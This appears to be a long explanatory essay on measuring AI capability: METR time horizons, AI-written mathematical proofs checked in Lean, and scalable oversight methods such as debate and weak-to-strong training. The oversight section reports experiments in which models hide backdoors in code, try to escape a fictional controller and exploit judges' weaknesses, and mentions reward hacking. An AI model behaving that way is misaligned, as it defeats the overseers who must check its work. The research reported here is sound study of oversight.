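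Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew a machine had written the work, and each had already answered the question in another way. The authors had also spent months on their questions, so they had more time than the machine. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, so a fault in one product is a less likely explanation. Developers have released stronger models since, and the researchers plan to repeat the exercise with some of them.

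Leading language models had already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can also give novices practical laboratory skill. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

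Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis pooling all five estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the uncertainty ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

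Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and a trial with current models might have different results. But their trial is a reason not to treat a written test as a measure of how well someone can do hands-on work. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner was poorly equipped to notice these errors.

### Time horizons

Each of these comparisons covers one kind of work at one moment. Time horizons are meant to measure progress on a common scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the testing organisation METR updates as it measures new models, defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the system is likely to succeed half the time.

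METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the agent usually finishes them much sooner.

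*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. The paper found that the horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Horizons are far shorter at 80% reliability. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% reliability and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

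Those figures are rough. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and METR (2026) gives a very uncertain estimate that allowing for errors in the human times would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. That would change the February figures to roughly 10 hours and 1 hour 16 minutes, which is still a wide gap. The 50% horizon may be good enough for a company that can check each result and discard the failures. A hospital or court that has to rely on the first answer would want reliability well above 80%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

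The failures also cluster in particular tasks, so a second try would not fix many of them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The current set in METR (2026) has 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. If a system solves nearly all of them, little data constrains the upper end of the curve, and one or two lucky results can move the estimate by many hours. METR added the warning in May 2026, on the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The leading systems may have kept improving at the same rate since then, or faster, but this set of tasks can no longer show whether they have.

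The scale also covers a narrow range of work. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, as a person would. The human times come from contractors who are new to the project, and someone who knows it well would be quicker. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark them. Agents do worse on messier work, and much worse when people judge the whole result, which fits what happened to the two research papers.

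### The normal-technology objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both among Kirgis's co-authors, doubt that machines will far surpass people in most fields. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They consider chess unusual because human players fall far short of perfect play, which left machines plenty of room to surpass them. In many other fields, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can perform, however intelligent, and people are already close to that limit.

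"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The forecasting results of 2026 do not settle whether the best human forecasters are near the limit of possible accuracy. The AI team that drew level with the professionals in the spring may have reached that limit, or it may have been on its way past them. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen argues that it was on its way past, and points out that AI systems still lose accuracy for mundane reasons, such as being unable to open certain web pages. He accepts that contests like the Metaculus Cup are closer to exhibition matches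 than to strict trials. If people are near the limit, the AI systems' lead should stay small in later contests against the best human teams.

The persuasion results don't contradict the prediction as worded, because participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. But the broader idea that skilled people are near the limit looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the AI shifted opinion by about 14 points and even the coached debaters managed only 9.7. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the slowed AI did no better than the debaters, and that the debaters had no simple software of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could use prepared answers. A human team with a good library of them might close much of the gap. The study by Kirgis and colleagues supports Narayanan and Kapoor's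 general scepticism, but it concerns research rather than persuasion.

Their other argument would still matter if AI outperformed people on every test. They say that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what counts for society, and that even a capable system has little power without money, access or authority. The persuasion study offers some support, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive system still has to reach people and hold their attention, which may matter more than how convincing it is. They find the wider consequences hard to predict. Influence could concentrate in the companies that build such systems and the campaigns that can afford them, but cheap, widely available persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. In either case the system would be serving companies, campaigns or charities, which the law already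 has ways to regulate.

The argument is weaker where a system can obtain access that nobody meant to give it, as AI agents did in the computer intrusions of 2026. It also depends on people being slow to hand over authority. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the AI company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An official who must decide by tomorrow has a reason to use the AI, even if a team of people would have been just as accurate given a week.

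## Mathematical proofs that experts can check but not yet understand

Unsolved problems can show whether a machine can go beyond what mathematicians already know, which benchmarks such as FrontierMath cannot. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI published AI-written work on hundreds of such problems, including some that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Experts accept several of the proofs as correct, mainly because a computer program has checked them, but say they have learned little from reading them. Their experience bears on the second premise, that people may be unable to follow a machine's results in the time they have.

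### The results of autumn 2026

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations every day to describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether the equations could break down for a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found such a breakdown. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, used roughly $6 million to $10 million of computing, and produced a 166-page proof. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* says the breakdown comes from a vortex that forms and intensifies. The agents needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean,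 a language in which a computer can check every step. A month later the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved, with a long review still ahead. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI will not claim the prize.

Mathematicians were already close to an answer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working towards one with AI tools. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Either way, the result is weak evidence that machines can find answers that experts could not.

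On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They objected that AI companies' race to solve problems conflicted with the mathematical community's aims. OpenAI then helped set up an independent advisory group, which recommended ways to release results but has no say in how fast the company pursues them.

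OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computing time equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company says most results came from a single prompt, but in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model to replicate them.

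The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, where a quantity called the real part equals 1/2. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A 199-page paper by the model contains a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. If so, the number of primes below x would differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the two limits are about 10^14 and 10^8. The result falls well short of the hypothesis, but nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width.

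### Counting the October results

Published counts of the October release differ because people have counted different things. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27% (about 100). By that claim, the model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems it attempted. The 9% figure counts all 372, including those with only partial progress.

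Leech and colleagues also report that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof, while Information Age (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results. Three hundred is 42% of 722, so both figures probably refer to manuscripts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results had formal proofs. This may describe the collection on its first day, since OpenAI promised to keep adding more. Coverage also varies by subject. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant to his field, only one of which had a Lean proof.

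OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof. The company also revised 14 others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists changes that range from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. More errors could spread in the same way. For example, the model's paper on whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either by 10 October.

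### The claims of 26 October

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about the smallest area in which a needle can turn round. That area can be as small as one likes. The conjecture is that a set containing a needle in every direction must still have the full dimension of the space it sits in. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI claims to have proved it in every dimension by proving a 1991 conjecture about how waves smooth out when averaged over time.

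The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Faster methods avoid trying them all, and their running time grows like c^n for some c smaller than 2. The hypothesis says that for 3-SAT, a standard version of the problem, no method can bring c arbitrarily close to 1. Hundreds of papers use it to argue that other problems are hard. OpenAI dates its disproof to 16 October and the Lean version to the following day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026).

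Even a correct disproof may have no immediate use. An algorithm with a running time of 2^(n^0.99), for instance, would refute the hypothesis but still take about 2^933 steps with 1,000 variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, agreed to examine the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. According to SmartMania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they stressed that their participation did not certify the proof. At the end of October, expert review of both this proof and the one on Kakeya was only beginning.

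The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI claims to have proved only existence. It published its material on the other two results but gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof to five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, who kept it private while they assessed it. The advisory group had warned a day earlier against choosing in advance who sees results first, because this gives unequal access and lets the company benefit from the reputations of those chosen.

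On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied that the model had proved existence. They published about a million lines of Lean code, which they had compared with the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. By late November they had released the written proof too, after complaints about secrecy. Their assessments of OpenAI's further claims about particle physics were still highly incomplete, as the physics blogger Peter Woit notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026).

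### How Lean checks a proof

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the rule that a statement B may join the list if A and "A implies B" are already on it. Checking such a list requires no insight, but writing one is so laborious that mathematicians rarely try.

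Lean makes the work practical with commands called tactics. OpenAI's *formal math* explains that each tactic turns the statement to be proved into easier ones, until nothing is left to prove. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : ℕ)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  use m + n
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if a and b are whole numbers with a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2k for some number k. The proof starts with "use", which supplies m + n as k and leaves Lean to check that a + b = 2(m + n). The "rw" line replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, which turns the equation into 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The "ring" tactic proves this by ordinary algebra. If the proof had supplied m + n + 1 instead, "ring" would have failed and Lean would have rejected the proof.

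Tactics are complicated programs and may contain bugs, but they only construct a proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that proof against Lean's basic rules. Someone who trusts the kernel and the axioms does not have to trust the author or follow the argument.

That makes Lean particularly useful for AI-written mathematics. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that people used to be able to spot bad mathematicians by their bad writing, and that AI has "broken that signal" because its proofs look convincing whether or not they are right. He thinks making AI systems write their proofs in a formal language would, in principle, solve most of this problem.

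Until recently, experts took years to translate a major proof into the proof-checking language Lean. In May 2026 Meta published an AI translation of 26 textbooks that was full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code that experts accepted, and by November the company could do the same job in 30 hours. Verification is becoming much faster, but this does not make 13 million lines of code easier to read.

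### Two gaps that Lean leaves

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If the theorem above had been mistyped with "a + a" in place of "a + b", Lean would still accept a proof. The theorem would be true, but it would not cover the sum of two different numbers, and it would not need the assumption that a is even. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022) records a real case. A reader noticed that one of OpenAI's formalised exercises had "f" where it should have had "g". Stanislas Polu, who had worked on the project, agreed that the mistake made the exercise much easier, although the proof was valid for the statement as typed.

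The dispute over Yang–Mills is a more serious example. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak existence", which means showing that a series of approximations to the theory has some limit without establishing that the limit has the properties physicists need. He argues that OpenAI has proved only this. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official description, nevertheless calls the proof a "very important milestone". Woit disputes whether the theorem proved in the Lean code deserves the description OpenAI gave it. His objection does not depend on any error in the code, so more checking by computer would not settle it.

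The risk depends on how much a formal statement has to define. The statement of the Riemann result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, so a specialist can compare it with the original claim. A statement about quantum fields needs many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning. Four days after the October release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

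The other gap is between the code and the paper that people read. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the 166-page paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

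If so, the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem is probably still right, but the proof is harder for mathematicians to learn from. In September they trusted it largely because the code had passed Lean's check. That check covers the argument in the code, but they had been studying the argument in the paper. A step in the paper could be wrong even though the theorem is true, so a reader who got stuck there could not assume that the fault was their own.

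### What mathematicians have learned

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said in September that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper did not teach mathematicians much as it stood. He complained that it does not separate the important parts from the routine ones or show how its ideas connect with other work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age that a senior colleague had tried to read one of the October papers, which was about a favourite problem of his, and would have rejected it if he had been a journal editor.

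Experts have learned more from some of the other results. A true theorem is useful even to someone who cannot follow its proof, because later work can assume it, and a disproof lets people stop building on a false conjecture. In the Riemann case, specialists could say within days roughly what was new. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and other researchers have already built on the result. Someone had edited the paper for readability (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*), which may have helped.

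### Bad writing, a backlog or a limit?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that experts struggle with these proofs because of bad writing and too little time. Gómez-Serrano expects that the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster calls OpenAI's paper terribly written, but says his own heavily AI-influenced paper, which he rushed out in response, is not very well written either. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. Balaban could hardly have come so close if the proof were beyond human comprehension.

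The number of manuscripts is itself a problem. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming, at about 40 pages. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that have Lean proofs. Referees can take years to review a single long paper, so a few weeks of confusion over 722 papers does not show that they are incomprehensible.

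Proofs by people have also taken years to absorb. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 after seven years of work. A referee then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles about another year to repair. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages and was not confirmed in a formal language until November 2026.

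The classification of finite simple groups catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no one person has fully understood it. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the proof in late 2026 and reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Buzzard is relaxed about proofs that no one person fully understands. He says that in some papers with 20 authors, each author understands only one part.

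The comparison is partly reassuring. A reader who doubts a step in a proof by 20 human authors can ask the person who wrote it, but a machine-written proof may contain steps that no person has ever understood. Mathematicians could ask an AI system to explain those steps, and within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, outside groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents. If such documents are accurate, the difficulty may be temporary. Hansen's finding is a reason to check that they describe the proof in the code and not a different one.

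### Cognitive closure and Deutsch's reply

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some explanations may be permanently beyond people. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. A monkey cannot grasp what an electron is, and McGinn sees no reason why human minds should lack such limits. He uses the idea to explain why philosophers have failed to understand how the brain produces consciousness. An AI system with different ways of forming concepts might understand things that are closed to people.

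The physicist David Deutsch rejects limits of this kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. His argument draws on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. If thinking is computation, another mind can surpass a human one only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with paper and machines. He thinks monkeys lack this general ability altogether, so he does not count them as a counterexample.

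Every step of a long Lean proof is simple enough for a patient person to check, so no step is closed to the human mind. A person checking one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year could get through the million lines of the Yang–Mills code in a little over eight years, but might still have no idea why the theorem is true. McGinn's defenders can say that the person lacks a concept, which more time would not supply. Deutsch can reply that forming the concept is also a computation, which a human brain could carry out once somebody found the right idea.

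The proofs of 2026 do not settle whether McGinn or Deutsch is right. They fit McGinn's idea poorly, because they prove statements that people wrote, and at least some of the proofs use methods that people invented. They do not confirm Deutsch's view either. That view sets no time limit on understanding, so no delay could refute it.

The law sets time limits, so people may have to act on a proof before anyone understands it, even if Deutsch is right that someone eventually will. Suppose an AI system produces a Lean-checked proof that a widely used encryption method is weak. Once specialists have confirmed that the formal statement describes the method correctly, a banking regulator can order banks to stop using it. But until someone understands the proof, the regulator may not know whether the replacement has the same weakness. If that takes mathematicians three years, the regulator still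 has to approve a replacement now, and a bank robbed in the second year cannot defend its choice with an explanation nobody has found yet.

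## How people can check a system more capable than they are

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 83 × 97 is a correct answer. The gap between finding and checking grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no publicly known method could recover them from their product on ordinary computers within a lifetime. A person can therefore check the work of a machine that is far better at finding factors. Mathematicians can similarly use Lean, a proof-checking program, to check formal proofs that they would struggle to find themselves.

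The answers to some legal questions are also easier to check than to find. A clerk can quickly confirm that a judgment exists after an AI system has found it among thousands. One exploding battery may be enough to show that a design is dangerous, though no single example can show that it is safe. There is also no quick way to check whether a surgeon took reasonable care, or whether a merger will raise prices within five years. A judge may find a machine's answers to questions like these almost as hard to check as to produce.

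Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger system. Most try to break a question the supervisor cannot check into smaller ones that the supervisor can.

### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and developers would train both to win through self-play.

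"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear every consideration about either place. But if both sides always choose their strongest reply, the single line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out. Similarly, a novice who cannot evaluate a single move by AlphaZero can watch two copies of it play to the end and count the score.

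Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve problems in the class P. If one system, Alice, may show it a proof, it can solve those in the class NP. If a second system, Bob, may reply, Alice wins on question q when she can find a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y Bob could make.

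Each extra round extends this pattern. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

A weak judge can settle a dispute about a long calculation by checking a single step. Suppose Alice states an account's balance after 1,048,576 transactions, Bob says she is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one transaction. Alice must first state the balance at the halfway point, after transaction 524,288. If Bob accepts that figure, the dispute is about the second half of the transactions, and if he rejects it, the dispute is about the first half. Alice then states the balance at the middle of the disputed half, and they repeat the process. Because 2^20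 is 1,048,576, twenty rounds leave one transaction, with an agreed balance before it and a disputed balance after it. The judge does the sum for that transaction. If Alice was honest throughout, the result will match her figure whichever transaction Bob's choices lead to.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends the theory to the judge's workload, measured by how many times the judge has to consult the transcript. For any problem that debate can settle, this number has to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of consultations.

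These results depend on strong assumptions, and Irving and colleagues present them only as analogies. The halving method requires each step to follow from the last by a fixed rule, as it does in a ledger but not in an argument about whether a hospital was careless. The evidence must also be genuine, since debating the result of a coin toss is useless if neither side can show the coin. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific articles that the debaters cited. Finally, the two systems must really oppose each other.

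Debate relies mainly on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether that is true depends on the judge and the subject. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because participants mostly failed to notice which of the AI's factual claims were false, though they had no second AI to point out the errors.

### Debate with human and AI judges

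*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and several variants on 507 people. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

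Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered the participant's questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate group had started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only about eight points above what guessing would achieve. Among judgments that participants rated at 85 or more out of 100 for confidence, 75% were correct, but only 28% of judgments met that standard.

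Combining participants' separate judgments in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting participants discuss the debate with each other added nothing. An agency that used debate might therefore do better to poll several officials separately than to have them discuss it together.

The results were worse when weaker AI models did the judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models changed little. Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss a debate in panels of seven. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those who were wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges who were right gave in less often than those who were wrong,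 at 11.1% compared with 27.8%.

One-sided advice seems to become more dangerous as the adviser improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and so became less accurate. A regulator that hears only from a developer's own system is in a similar position. But experiments of this kind may make one-sided advice look worse than it is, because the experimenters often make the adviser defend an answer it would not otherwise give.

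In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided that problem by having a strong model propose its own solution to a coding or logic problem. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it after seeing both the whole problem and the solution. In earlier experiments, debaters could often quote from a text hidden from the judge, so some of the benefit of debate may have come from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments.

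Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

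Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for questions without a definite answer. But it suggests that before relying on a critic, an auditor could test both the critic and the judge on problems with known solutions.

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train systems, and researchers have only recently begun to test it for that purpose. According to Carro and colleagues, the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than training on a single AI judge's ratings appeared in 2026. In another experiment, the debaters became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

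### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Another approach is to accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and study whether a strong model can learn from flawed instruction without copying the flaws. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, introduced a way to test this by training a stronger model on the answers of a weaker one, which takes the place of the human supervisor. The strong model should already have most of the relevant knowledge from earlier training, so the weak answers may only need to show it which task to perform. Ideally, its answers would then differ from the supervisor's wherever the supervisor was wrong. Elasky and colleagues credit this work with showing that weak supervision can bring out strong capabilities.

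A model can learn to outperform the person who labels its training data if that person's mistakes are random. Suppose a junior doctor labels 10,000 scans and gets one in ten wrong through random slips. Because the slips have no pattern, the model can still learn what the correct labels have in common. But if the doctor misses the same rare tumour every time, the model may learn to miss it too.

Later theory supports this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the errors of a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor. It finds that the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to perform well on new cases and be realistic about how likely its answers are to be right. Too much training makes the strong model imitate the supervisor's mistakes. For problems with numerical answers,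 the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model will outperform its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

That proof is less useful to a regulator because no one can tell whether its assumptions hold for a particular system. When a strong model disagrees with its supervisor, the supervisor cannot easily tell whether the model is correcting a mistake or making one. Weak-to-strong training may therefore produce a better system without giving people a way to verify that it is better.

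### Oversight as the capability gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system gets stronger. They had language models play four games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and another tried to prevent that. They scored both with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating in that game minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

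Engels and colleagues measured how models' ratings in particular games rose with their general ratings, which came from a website where people vote on models' answers. They used the trends to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance of success each would give only a 51% chance overall.

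The table shows the estimated chance of success when the final system has a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

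These rates fall further as the capability gap widens. Debate appears to work much better than the other methods, but a judge would be right half the time just by guessing between the two sides. More encouragingly, judges improved as their general ability rose, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

The figures do not estimate the chance that a real system will escape control, because the models were instructed to play a part, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and the calculation assumes that trends among the models of early 2025 continue. But Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators expect the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody has shown that nested oversight could come close to that reliability.

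### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

People could also narrow the gap by learning from the machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for patterns in its network's internal numbers that consistently separated the two. They kept a pattern, which they called a concept, only if examples of it improved the play of an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed concepts they could describe just as well using patterns from human games.

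Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
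| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal to induce Black to advance a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This exposed the black king just enough for White to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still have the better position. Players can follow the sequence once they see it, but it contradicts principles they have long applied.

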